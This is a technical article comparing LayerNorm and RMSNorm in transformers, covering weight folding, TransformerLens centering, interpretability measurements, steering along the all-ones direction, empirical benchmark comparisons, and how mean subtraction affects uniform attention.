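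Concatenating vectors (joining them end to end) prevents exact folding because centering each part separately gives a different result from centering the whole. For example, concatenating (1, 3) and (10, 20) and then centering gives (−7.5, −5.5, 1.5, 11.5), while centering each vector first and then concatenating gives (−1, 1, −5, 5).

Dropout causes a similar problem during training because it sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero. If it zeroes the first coordinate of the mean-zero vector (3, −1, 1, −3), the result is (0, −1, 1, −3), which has mean −0.75. Dropout between a layer's output and the stream therefore undoes the effect of centering the weights. Dropout is off after training, so a finished model can still be converted exactly.

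RMSNorm uses about 4d fewer additions per vector than LayerNorm and the same number of multiplications and divisions. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* reports that inference took 2% to 12% less time with RMSNorm on an A100 GPU. The tests covered GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, OPT and Phi, in batches of two 1,024-token texts. Finding and folding the LayerNorms took less than a tenth of a second on the same GPU, and the time saved over 36 to 113 short runs made up for it.

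Jiang and colleagues found that folding saved 1% to 9% of inference time on vision transformers and up to 10% on small versions of GPT-3. In GPT-3 XL and larger versions, matrix multiplications take up most of the time and normalization less than 1%, so folding could save no more than that. Storing the matrices in 8 bits made the multiplications faster and raised normalization's share to 10% in two of these models, where folding then saved 4%. Training time fell by only 1% to 2.5% on vision transformers, partly because the weights change at every step and must be centered again.

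### Post-norm transformers

A post-norm transformer doesn't have one fixed direction that every layer ignores. Its layers read LayerNorm's final output, z = Γy + β, directly.

There are still only d − 1 independent dimensions at each point. With γ = (2, 1, 1, 1) and no bias, every output satisfies

z₁/2 + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ = 0,

so z₁ follows from the other three coordinates. The missing direction changes at the next LayerNorm, which has its own gain. The next layer can respond to the mean of z, but the mean carries no information of its own, since it follows from the centered vector. In the example, subtracting the mean from z and then applying the equation is enough to recover it.

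This makes folding harder. Centering a layer's output weights is still harmless, because the next LayerNorm would remove the mean anyway. But that output is added to the old stream vector z, and the layer needs z with its mean, while an RMSNorm after the addition would need z without it. Jiang and colleagues point out that this requires an explicit subtraction whenever LayerNorm has a gain and bias, which cancels some of the time saved.

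An exact conversion of BERT, a post-norm model, would need the extra subtractions, because its LayerNorms have gains and biases that can give their output a nonzero mean. One analysis counts 24 of BERT's 25 LayerNorms as foldable without added centering, but it leaves out the gain and bias for simplicity and so treats the output as always having mean zero. The same simplification affects the count for BLOOM, which is pre-norm but normalizes its embeddings before they enter the stream. One subtraction at the start would be enough for BLOOM, because all the later layers read the stream through LayerNorms.

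### Raw and centered activations in TransformerLens

Interpretability researchers often fold the mean subtraction into the weights to make activations easier to analyze. The older loader in TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing activations, centered the weights of LayerNorm models by default. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loader that keeps the published weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. Two researchers can therefore record GPT-2's residual stream at the same layer for the same text and get different vectors. If they changed no other settings, the vectors differ only by a multiple of **1**, and every layer behaves identically in both versions.

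The library also centers the weights that read from the stream. If r is a row of a reading matrix, its dot product with LayerNorm's output is r · (Γy + β) = (Γr) · y + r · β. Since y has mean zero, any component of Γr along **1** contributes nothing, so the library can remove it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* centers these weights only after folding in the gain, since centering first can change the dot product. For example, if γ = (2, 1, 1, 1), r = (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34), the dot product of r with Γy is 1.34, but centering r first would turn it into the zero vector. Folding in the gain first gives (2, 1, 1, 1), and centering this gives (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), whose dot product with y is still 1.34.

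TransformerLens also centers the output matrix, a step unrelated to LayerNorm. It subtracts the average over all the tokens in the vocabulary, which shifts every token's raw score by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A processed model's raw scores can therefore differ from the published model's, even though centering the writing weights does not affect the scores.

In an RMSNorm model, layers can read the mean, so centering the reading or writing weights would change the model's predictions. According to the documentation, users should turn off centering of the reading weights for such models. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* also has an option for models that use LayerNorm in their blocks but end with an RMSNorm. The output layer of such a model can read the component along **1**, so all d dimensions are usable.

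### Norms, similarities and reconstruction errors

Many common measurements treat all directions in the stream alike, so in a raw LayerNorm model they include a component that no layer uses. For this reason, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends centered weights for studying the stream's length, or norm. For example, the raw vector (5, 1, 3, −1) has squared length 36, of which the layers can use only 20. If the mean changes from layer to layer, the norm can rise or fall while the centered vector stays the same.

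Cosine similarity can be even more misleading. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Take the opposite vectors (3, −1, 1, −3) and (−3, 1, −1, 3), and add 10 to every coordinate of both. Their cosine similarity rises from −1 to

(−20 + 400)/(20 + 400) ≈ 0.90.

The raw vectors look nearly identical, but LayerNorm's normalized outputs for them are exact opposites. A shared mean pulls similarities toward 1, and means of opposite sign pull them toward −1.

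Reconstruction errors have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. They usually judge it by the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. If e is the difference between the two, then

‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + d · (mean of e)²,

and the second term has no effect on a pre-norm LayerNorm model. Errors of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) both have squared length 4, but putting the rebuilt vector back into the model would change nothing in the first case and could change the prediction in the second.

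The share of variance that an autoencoder explains in raw activations can be higher or lower than the share it explains after LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Suppose 20% of the raw variance lies along the all-ones direction **1**. An autoencoder that captures all of this and half of the rest explains 60% of the raw variance but only 50% of the variance that remains after mean subtraction. One that captures none of the variance along **1** and three quarters of the rest also explains 60% of the raw variance, but 75% of what remains. Training on raw activations can also lead the autoencoder to use features to represent a component that LayerNorm removes.

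Multiplying the activations by P before measuring them removes these distortions and gives the same stream vectors as centering the writing weights. The practical effect depends on the size of the activations' component along **1** in a given model.

### Steering along the all-ones direction

Steering means adding a vector to the stream while a model runs, to change its behavior. Adding c · **1** to the stream of a pre-norm LayerNorm model leaves the predictions unchanged for any c, because every later LayerNorm removes it. Deleting the component along **1**, or replacing it with the component from another text, also has no effect.

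Most steering vectors point partly along **1**, and mean subtraction removes that part, so only the centered part has an effect. For example, the vector (3, 1, 1, 1) has length 3.46 and mean 1.5. Its centered part, (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), has length 1.73, half the original. Researchers often compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length to check that direction matters and not just length. In a d-dimensional residual stream, centering removes on average only 1/d of a random vector's squared length. If the steering vector loses a much larger share, the comparison underestimates its effect, so it is fairer to match the lengths after centering.

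In a post-norm model, adding c · **1** after a LayerNorm can have an effect, because it can change what the next layer writes.

Even in a pre-norm model, a very large c can cause rounding errors. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024. Adding 1,000 to each coordinate of (5, 1, 3, −1) should give (1005, 1001, 1003, 999), but in bfloat16 it gives (1004, 1000, 1004, 1000). Centering then gives (2, −2, 2, −2) instead of (3, −1, 1, −3).

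## What RMSNorm keeps and what it gives up

In a transformer that uses RMSNorm, adding c · **1** to the residual stream generally changes the predictions. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same positive number, so before the gain is applied, its output points in the same direction as its input. This preserves the component along **1** up to scale, and the next layer can use it.

For x = (5, 1, 3, −1), the squared coordinates have mean 9, so the root mean square (RMS) is 3. With gain 1, RMSNorm returns about (1.67, 0.33, 1, −0.33). This output has mean 0.67, while LayerNorm's normalized output always has mean 0.

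What RMSNorm discards is the input's length. Doubling x also doubles its RMS, so the output does not change. If r is the RMS and y = x/r, the Jacobian without ε is

J = (1/r) Γ (I − (1/d)yyᵀ).

LayerNorm's Jacobian contains a term, −(1/d)**11**ᵀ, that removes changes along **1**. RMSNorm's Jacobian lacks this term, so if no gain is zero, the only small changes that have no effect are those along x itself. That direction depends on the input, so no single direction has no effect at every input. For example, adding 0.1 · (5, 1, 3, −1) does nothing at x = (5, 1, 3, −1) but changes the output at x = (1, −1, −1, 1).

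*Dead Directions* (2026) uses this difference to make a prediction about recorded activations. LayerNorm outputs have exactly zero variance along (1/γ₁, ..., 1/γ_d), which anyone can compute from the published gains without running the model. RMSNorm has no such direction fixed in advance, although a particular model's outputs might still vary very little along some direction.

The next weight matrix also has more working parameters after RMSNorm than after LayerNorm. If the gains are all 1, adding the same number to every entry in one row of the matrix has no effect after LayerNorm, because the inputs sum to zero. One number in each row is therefore redundant. In *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, Chun (2026) quantifies this with the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity which here equals half the number of working parameters. For a matrix with m rows,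 LayerNorm lowers the coefficient by m/2, and RMSNorm does not lower it. The proof covers a single linear layer with squared loss, and its extension to deep networks is a conjecture. The redundant numbers make up only 1/d of the matrix.

### A large mean shrinks everything else

Pythagoras's theorem splits the squared length of x into ‖Px‖² + dμ². Dividing by d gives

RMS² = σ² + μ²,

which for the example is 9 = 5 + 4. LayerNorm divides by σ and RMSNorm by √(σ² + μ²), so a nonzero mean makes RMSNorm shrink the centered part of the vector more than LayerNorm would. In the example, RMSNorm divides the centered part (3, −1, 1, −3) by 3 instead of √5. The result has length 1.49 instead of 2.

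Adding 10 to every coordinate makes the effect much stronger. The new vector is (15, 11, 13, 9), with mean 12 and the same variance of 5, so its RMS is √149, or about 12.2. RMSNorm returns about (1.23, 0.90, 1.07, 0.74). The output still has length 2, but the length of its mean-zero part has dropped to 0.37. The shift reduces the differences between the output's coordinates to about a quarter of their former size, whereas it would not change LayerNorm's output.

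The mean-zero part of RMSNorm's output is LayerNorm's normalized output multiplied by σ/√(σ² + μ²). This factor is 0.995 when the mean μ is a tenth of the standard deviation σ, 0.71 when they are equal and 0.1 when the mean is ten times as large. Larger weights in the next layer can make up for a mean that is the same for every token, but fixed weights can't correct for one that varies from token to token.

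In an RMSNorm model, a large component along any direction, including the all-ones direction **1**, shrinks the components at right angles to it. The same happens under LayerNorm for every direction in the mean-zero subspace, but not for **1**. An RMSNorm model could therefore use **1** to control the scale of the other components, much as entropy neurons use directions that the output matrix maps to zero.

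### When the two normalizations agree

*Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) writes LayerNorm, without its gain and bias, as RMSNorm applied to the centered vector:

LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(Px).

With equal, nonzero gains and no bias, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output exactly when the mean μ of x is zero. In that case Px = x, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. Otherwise, before the gains are applied, RMSNorm's output has mean μ/RMS, while LayerNorm's has mean zero. Centering the weights that write to the residual stream guarantees μ = 0, which allows an exact conversion from LayerNorm to RMSNorm.

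RMSNorm and LayerNorm give similar outputs when the mean is small. If μ is a tenth of σ, RMSNorm's output has a mean of about 0.1 and a centered part only 0.5% shorter than LayerNorm's. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) relies on this to convert Orion, a language model with LayerNorm, to the Llama architecture, which uses RMSNorm. Orion's activations had means near zero, and the best-fitting RMSNorm gains differed from the original LayerNorm gains by only 1.9%. Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B gave similar values. RMSNorm has no bias term, so a later round of training had to compensate for the loss of LayerNorm's biases.

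### The case that centering is dispensable

Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm because they hypothesized that LayerNorm works because rescaling the inputs or weights doesn't change its output, and that its invariance to shifts contributes little. They argued that subtracting the mean does not reduce the variance of hidden states or gradients. To show what RMSNorm preserves, they listed the changes that leave a normalized layer's output the same, assuming that the normalization comes directly after a weight matrix.

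| Change | BatchNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the weight matrix by a positive number | Same output | Same output | Same output |
| Add one row vector to every row of the matrix | Different | Same output | Different |
| Multiply a single row of the matrix | Same output | Different | Different |
| Multiply all inputs in the dataset by one number | Same output | Same output | Same output |
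| Add one vector to all inputs in the dataset | Same output | Different | Different |
| Multiply a single input | Different | Same output | Same output |

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only in the second row. With either one, the output doesn't depend on the scale of the weight matrix, which also helps to regulate training. Doubling the matrix halves the gradient with respect to it, so as the weights grow, each training step changes them by a smaller proportion, as if the learning rate had fallen.

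Unlike Ba and colleagues, Zhang and Sennrich compared models that differed only in whether they subtracted the mean. They trained English-to-German translation models on 4.5 million sentence pairs. On two test sets, a transformer had BLEU scores of 26.6 and 27.7 with LayerNorm and 26.8 and 27.7 with RMSNorm. It failed to train without normalization. A recurrent model scored 22.6 and 23.6 with LayerNorm and 22.4 and 23.7 with RMSNorm. The gap was clearest in a convolutional network that classified small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its test error was 10.49% with LayerNorm and 8.83% with RMSNorm. But LayerNorm suited that network badly, since the network's error was lower (8.96%) with no normalization.

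RMSNorm also brought the mean closer to zero without subtracting it. In part of the recurrent translation model, the activations had an average mean of −1.60 without normalization, −0.73 with RMSNorm and −0.51 with LayerNorm. Their standard deviation was 3.04 without normalization and about 1.5 with either method.

In another test, the researchers started the recurrent model's weights around 0.2 instead of zero. The LayerNorm model became very unstable, while the RMSNorm model was more robust, though both did worse than with ordinary starting weights. This happened even though LayerNorm cancels a shift common to all the rows of the matrix before it, which should have given it the advantage.

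Zhang and Sennrich report savings of 7% to 64% in running time. The 64% came from a variant that estimates the RMS from only 6.25% of the coordinates, in a model that matches images with captions. Ordinary RMSNorm saved 41% there. The saving also varied with the software. For the same kind of recurrent translation model, it was 34% in Theano, 25% in TensorFlow and 11% in PyTorch. For the transformer, RMSNorm saved 7% and the partial variant 9%.

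### Where RMSNorm has replaced LayerNorm

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Bug or Feature²* that most open-weight language models released after 2023, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm rather than LayerNorm. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, call RMSNorm the "de facto standard normalization".

Centering is still common in models that process or generate images. According to Shvetsov and colleagues, classical vision transformers keep LayerNorm. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, often center too. Older diffusion models, built on a convolutional design called the U-Net, use GroupNorm, which subtracts a separate mean for each group of channels. Diffusion transformers use an adaptive LayerNorm whose gain and bias depend on the current noise level and what the image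 should show. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use RMSNorm on the queries and keys and adaptive LayerNorm elsewhere.

Part of the reason may be inheritance. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe in *ViT-5* that the core design of vision transformers has hardly changed since 2020, and recent systems such as SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL still encode images with essentially the original design. Their updated vision transformer uses RMSNorm throughout. As the backbone of a diffusion model, it improved FID, an error score for generated images, from 2.06 to 1.84. A diffusion model can therefore do well with an RMSNorm backbone, but this result doesn't show that RMSNorm caused the improvement, because the new backbone also changed several other components.

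### Evidence that centering helps training

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* argues, by contrast, that centering keeps activations in a steadier range. The researchers trained MLPs of 6, 15 and 35 layers on CIFAR-10, and MLPs of 65 and 100 layers with residual connections on MNIST. Throughout training, the length and mean of the last layer's input varied much more with RMSNorm than with LayerNorm.

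In the networks without residual connections, LayerNorm did not give shorter inputs than RMSNorm at every layer, but with RMSNorm the input length oscillated between layers and spiked sharply at the last one. In the networks with residual connections, LayerNorm gave shorter inputs at every layer, and their length was nearly constant. Every network reached 100% training accuracy with either method, so steadier activations made no difference to whether these networks could fit their training data.

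The same paper has more direct evidence from a transformer trained on Multi30K, a translation dataset of about 30,000 image captions. After the first 100 of 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, plain RMSNorm trailed LayerNorm. A third version used RMSNorm but centered the weights during training, which would match LayerNorm exactly if the model had no dropout. It finished slightly behind LayerNorm and ahead of plain RMSNorm. One would expect this order if centering itself helped. In results averaged over five runs on AG News, a text classification dataset, plain RMSNorm again trailed during training and was less stable.

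However, Zhang and Sennrich found no such gap in translation with about 150 times as many sentence pairs. The best method may also differ between a thousand passes through a small dataset and a few passes through a large one.

The image results are weaker evidence for centering. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class image dataset, a small Swin transformer averaged 57.27% accuracy over three runs with LayerNorm, 57.08% with RMSNorm, and 57.77% with the version that has centered weights. That version should behave much like LayerNorm, yet it scored 0.50 points higher, so the 0.19-point gap between LayerNorm and plain RMSNorm is little evidence about centering. A language model with 350 million parameters, first trained with LayerNorm and then fine-tuned on instructions, had a test loss of 0.2553 with LayerNorm and 0.2526 after a switch to RMSNorm.

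Centering may have another benefit. Shvetsov and colleagues argue that it suppresses a drift toward negative weights early in training, while RMSNorm does not. The drift arises because common activation functions such as ReLU and GELU produce outputs that are mostly positive or positive on average. This tends to push the weights applied to those outputs toward negative values, which in turn makes more of the next layer's values negative. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so many neurons become inactive.

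Their measurements support this more for BatchNorm than for LayerNorm. In a ReLU network with BatchNorm, 43.6% of the values entering the activation functions were negative. In small ReLU MLPs, the share was 68.6% with LayerNorm and 68.4% with RMSNorm. The small MLPs were also more accurate with RMSNorm than with LayerNorm for all six activation functions tested, by 2.7 to 7.6 percentage points. The drift is also not clearly harmful, because performance across several architectures hardly fell until about 70% of activations were zero.

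### Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IBNorm*, trained four Llama-style models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and two sizes of GPT-2, separately with each normalization, and tested them on two collections of language benchmarks, LLM Leaderboards I and II. LayerNorm scored higher on Leaderboard I for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.37 percentage points, but RMSNorm scored higher on Leaderboard II for four of the six. The consistent lead on Leaderboard I hints at a real but tiny advantage for LayerNorm. Models this small also score close to chance on some tasks, so their average scores are a weak measure of quality.

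Two other comparisons used perplexity or the loss on held-out text, which are more sensitive at this scale. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) trained 64-million-parameter language models on 1 million and 118 million tokens, and in both cases found that the losses with LayerNorm and RMSNorm were within 0.7% of each other. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) reports a much larger gap, in favor of RMSNorm, for a 153-million-parameter language model without attention. The researchers had chosen the model's other settings while using RMSNorm, which may have put LayerNorm at a disadvantage. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that the two methods performed similarly on logic problems, though RMSNorm did slightly better on unfamiliar ones when the model included MLP layers.

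For images, Wang and colleagues also started from a finished design built around RMSNorm. When they replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm and retrained on the full ImageNet-1k dataset, accuracy fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.20 points in models with 22, 87 and 304 million parameters. Zou and colleagues trained a more conventional vision transformer on ImageNet and found that accuracy was half a point higher with LayerNorm than with RMSNorm.

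| Source | Model | Measure | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* | 64M language model, 118M tokens | Loss (lower is better) | 3.631 | 3.635 |
| *Don't Pay Attention* | 153M language model without attention, 10B tokens | Perplexity (lower is better) | 30.93 | 28.02 |
| Zou and colleagues | 1B Llama-style model | Leaderboard I average | 31.38% | 31.34% |
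| Zou and colleagues | 1B Llama-style model | Leaderboard II average | 20.53% | 20.19% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | 71.54% | 71.03% |
| Wang and colleagues | 304M vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | 84.66% | 84.86% |

One reason to expect results this close in pre-norm transformers is that a LayerNorm model of width d computes the same function as some RMSNorm model of width d − 1. Apart from that one dimension, centering can help or hurt only by changing training. An RMSNorm model can also learn to keep its means small if large ones hurt performance, because the gradient reaches the component along **1**. None of these comparisons goes beyond 1 billion parameters, so they can't rule out an effect on the stability of much larger training runs.

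## How the projection helps attention weigh all tokens equally

One proposed benefit of mean subtraction concerns attention. Brody and colleagues argued in 2023 that it makes it easier for an attention layer to learn to give every token the same weight, so that the layer's output is a plain average over the sequence. Such an average is useful for counting. In the sequence a, a, b, b, b, c, c, equal weights of 1/7 combine the value vectors into

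(2/7)v_a + (3/7)v_b + (2/7)v_c,

and later weights can use these proportions to find that b is the most common token. Unequal attention weights would distort the proportions.

### A query that scores every token zero

Leave out LayerNorm's gain and bias for now, so that the attention layer reads the normalized vectors yᵢ and yⱼ. It computes the query W_Q yᵢ and the key W_K yⱼ, and their score is

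sᵢⱼ = (W_Q yᵢ) · (W_K yⱼ) / √d_key = (W_Kᵀ W_Q yᵢ / √d_key) · yⱼ.

The second form moves the key matrix to the query's side. Brody and colleagues use this form, but they call the whole bracket the "query" and the normalized vector yⱼ the "key", which differs from the usual meaning of both words. The bracket is the effective query, uᵢ, which has d coordinates and includes both weight matrices.

Their statement that all keys are orthogonal to **1** is therefore about the vectors yⱼ. It is generally false for the ordinary keys W_K yⱼ, because W_K can map a mean-zero vector to one pointing in any direction. In a model with many heads, the ordinary keys don't even have d coordinates.

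The coordinates of every yⱼ sum to zero, so if uᵢ = c**1**, then uᵢ · yⱼ = 0 for every j. Softmax turns these n equal scores into weights of 1/n, whatever the tokens are.

LayerNorm maps the token input (5, 1, 3, −1) to about (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34) and leaves a second input, (1, −1, −1, 1), unchanged. Both outputs have a dot product of zero with the effective query (1, 1, 1, 1), so each token gets a weight of 0.5. RMSNorm also leaves the second input unchanged, but it maps the first to about (1.67, 0.33, 1, −0.33). The scores are then 2.67 and 0, and the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06.

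### Restoring the gain and bias

Brody and colleagues drop the gain and bias for simplicity, but the argument survives with a small change. Attention now reads z = Γy + β, and Γy is orthogonal to (1/γ₁, ..., 1/γ_d) instead of **1**. If the effective query is c times that vector, its score with any z is

c Σₘ (1/γₘ)(γₘyₘ + βₘ) = c Σₘ yₘ + c Σₘ βₘ/γₘ,

where m runs over the coordinates. The first sum on the right is zero. The second does not depend on the token, so it adds the same constant to every score and cancels in softmax. With γ = (2, 1, 1, 1) and β = (1, 0, 2, 0), for example, the effective query (½, 1, 1, 1) gives every token a score of 2.5.

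The part of β that enters through the keys doesn't affect attention for any query. It adds the same vector W_Kβ to every key, just as a learned key bias would. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür proved in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) that key biases are redundant. When they replaced the key biases in every attention layer of a trained RoBERTa-large model with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences stayed at 96.4%. Randomizing the query biases in the same way reduced accuracy to 70.1%, and randomizing the value biases reduced it to 49.1%. LayerNorm's β also enters the queries and values, so β as a whole is not redundant.

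*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) separates attention scores in a similar way. It folds the centering, the gain and the bias into the query and key matrices, which splits each score into a part that depends on the key's token and a part that is constant for a given query.

The constant cancels only because softmax runs over the keys. Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, study a case where softmax runs over the queries instead. In Slot Attention, a few vectors called slots supply the queries and compete for each part of an image. The keys lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional flat space that the bias generally shifts away from the origin. Each slot's query therefore has a component that adds the same amount to its scores with all parts of the image. This component lies along the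 direction that allows equal weights in ordinary attention, but Krimmel and colleagues interpret it as a possible built-in weight for the slot, which would make the slot attract more or less of the image regardless of content.

### The majority experiment

Brody and colleagues tested their idea on a task they call majority, in which a model must output the most frequent token in a sequence, even if that token makes up less than half of it. The model gives this answer at every position, so the correct output for a, a, b, b, b, c, c is b seven times. They used 80,000 sequences for training and 20,000 for testing, each with 50 tokens from 20 classes.

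The model was a transformer with one layer, one attention head, d = 8 and 584 learned parameters. The researchers trained it with standard LayerNorm and with a version that skips the mean subtraction, using 10 random seeds for each. Both versions learned the task, but the one without mean subtraction needed about three times as many steps. Test accuracy followed the same pattern.

They also measured the angle between the effective queries and **1**. With the projection, the angle fell during training, and they concluded that the model had learned to use the direction orthogonal to all the keys.

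The angle between the effective queries and **1** is weaker evidence than the training speed. LayerNorm's outputs have no component along **1**, so the scores depend only on the centered part of the effective query, Puᵢ. Equal attention requires Puᵢ to be close to zero, which leaves uᵢ lying almost entirely along **1**. Any LayerNorm model that learns equal attention will therefore show this alignment, unless its effective queries vanish. A larger component along **1** doesn't directly lower the loss either. With equal gains, the gradient for each row of W_K is a weighted sum of mean-zero vectors, so its entries also sum to zero. Without the projection, the scores depend on all of uᵢ, so all of it has to shrink and its final angle is arbitrary. Plotting the length of Puᵢ would have been more informative.

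The comparison may also have changed more than the mean subtraction. As the paper describes it, the second version replaces x − μ**1** with x but still divides by the standard deviation σ. RMSNorm would divide by the root mean square, which gives every output length √d. For vectors with four entries, that length is 2. Dividing (5, 1, 3, −1) by its standard deviation instead gives a vector of length 2.68, and dividing (15, 11, 13, 9), which has the same standard deviation, gives one of length 10.9. Longer vectors get more extreme scores, which makes equal attention harder to reach. If the code follows the description, these uneven lengths could explain some of the threefold difference, and proper RMSNorm might do better.

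The paper's other main result concerns "unselectable" keys, which lie inside the region spanned by the other keys, so no query can give them the highest score. In a small language model, at least 32% of the keys in each layer were unselectable without scaling, and none were with it. Scaling, which divides by σ, removes unselectable keys by putting all the vectors on one sphere. Centering alone would not be enough, according to an undated summary from Brody and Yahav's university, the Technion.

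### A zero query also gives equal attention

An attention head can weigh all tokens equally without the projection. If W_Q = 0, every query is zero, so every score is zero and every token gets the same weight. This works with LayerNorm, RMSNorm or no normalization. The weights are also nearly equal when the query is close to zero. For example, scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

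With LayerNorm, the two solutions compute the same function. When TransformerLens centers the key matrix after folding in the gain, it removes the all-ones component from every effective query. An effective query of (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), but the attention weights don't change. A researcher who looks only at the processed weights therefore can't tell which solution the original model had.

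Attention can weigh all tokens equally without the projection, so any benefit must come from making this easier to learn. Brody and colleagues describe their results in terms of expressivity, which usually means what a network can compute. But they explain in the introduction that LayerNorm makes certain functions easier to learn, which fits their experiment better.

Since the projection is linear, an RMSNorm model could learn embeddings and writing weights whose outputs have mean zero. Its effective queries could then use **1** as a LayerNorm model's can. It could also keep another direction empty and use that instead. LayerNorm provides an empty direction from the first training step, while an RMSNorm model has to create one or shrink its queries.

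Some models normalize the queries and keys. This makes a zero query harder to reach, because normalization scales short queries up to the standard length, so the gain on the queries would have to be close to zero. Even for these models, *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that for any attention layer with LayerNorm on its queries and keys, there is one with RMSNorm that gives the same output, and vice versa.

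### How hard equal attention is to learn

Gradient descent might have trouble keeping attention even. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022) measures how strongly the attention weights αⱼ respond to changes in the scores. The matrix of derivatives has eigenvalues that add up to

Σⱼ αⱼ(1 − αⱼ) = 1 − Σⱼ αⱼ²,

which is largest when all the weights are equal. For two tokens it is 0.5 at weights of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 at (0.9, 0.1). The paper infers that a single training step can break equal attention, which makes it perhaps the least stable pattern to learn.

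Vision transformers learn fairly even attention on their own. The paper measures evenness by entropy, which is at most about 5.3 for 197 tokens, and finds layer averages as high as 4.4. It then builds averaging into the model by replacing each token's vector, at the end of every MLP block, with the mean of that vector and the average vector over all tokens. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.2% to 73.2% in a tiny vision transformer, from 79.9% to 80.5% in a small one, and from 81.8% to 82.0% in a base-sized one.

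Classical vision transformers use LayerNorm, so these models could already use the all-ones direction for equal attention. They still improved, which suggests the projection had not made averaging as easy as it could be. This is unsurprising, because the projection stops only one component of the effective query from affecting the attention weights, and softmax is as sensitive as before to changes in the other d − 1.

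Attention that is too uniform can also slow training. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) examined vision transformers that struggled with multi-step tasks in which the model first has to find and compare certain indicators in the image. Attention over the regions with the indicators was small and uniform, so W_Q and W_K received only small gradients and the model was slow to learn which regions to attend to.

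The two findings are compatible. When n tokens share the attention equally, the derivative of one token's weight with respect to its own score is (1/n)(1 − 1/n). For 197 tokens this is about 0.005, compared with 0.25 for a token whose weight is one half. Each derivative is tiny, but there are so many that their total is large. A model can therefore move away from exact equality easily and still take a long time to focus on the few tokens that matter.

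Equal attention also makes the tokens more alike. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) analyzed networks of attention layers with no MLP layers or residual connections. They proved that without normalization, the token vectors converge exponentially to a common vector under most attention patterns used in practice. The convergence rate in their bound is faster when attention is more even. If every token attends equally to every token, a single such layer gives them all the same vector. The Majority task requires this because its answer is the same at every position. Most language tasks require different predictions at different positions, so a model can't rely on averaging alone for them.

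### Why the advantage should fade in wider models

Brody and colleagues report that the effects of LayerNorm's geometry appear mainly in small models. They suggest that when d is large, gradient descent can find other ways to compute majority. They don't work this out mathematically, but counting dimensions, which they don't do in their paper, gives one possible reason.

Let W = W_KᵀW_Q/√d_key, so that the effective query is Wyᵢ and the score is yⱼᵀWyᵢ. Suppose for now that W can be any d × d matrix. For attention to be equal on every possible input, the score must not depend on yⱼ. LayerNorm can output −yⱼ as well as yⱼ, and their scores have opposite signs, so the common score can only be zero. Since the vectors y cover every direction in the mean-zero subspace, this means

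PWP = 0.

In a basis whose last axis is **1**/√d, PWP is the block of W formed by its first d − 1 rows and columns. These (d − 1)² entries have to be zero. The entries in the last row and column can take any values, which leaves

d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1

free dimensions. With RMSNorm and equal gains, the vectors y cover all d dimensions, so the same reasoning gives W = 0 and leaves no freedom.

| Width d | Entries of W | Free dimensions with the projection | Share |
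|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 15 | 23% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 127 | 3.1% |
| 768 | 589,824 | 1,535 | 0.26% |
| 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 8,191 | 0.05% |

At d = 8, training has to bring 49 numbers close to zero instead of 64. At d = 4,096, the reduction is negligible. This agrees with the reported fading but doesn't fully explain the experiment, because having 15 fewer conditions out of 64 seems too small an advantage to cut training time to a third.

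The count is different for real attention heads because their matrices have low rank. If queries and keys have 128 coordinates, W has rank at most 128. For d = 4,096, the set of such matrices has 128 × (2 × 4,096 − 128) = 1,032,192 dimensions. Every matrix with PWP = 0 has rank 2 or less, so the head can still represent all of them. The 8,191 free dimensions are now about 0.8% of the total, which is still small.

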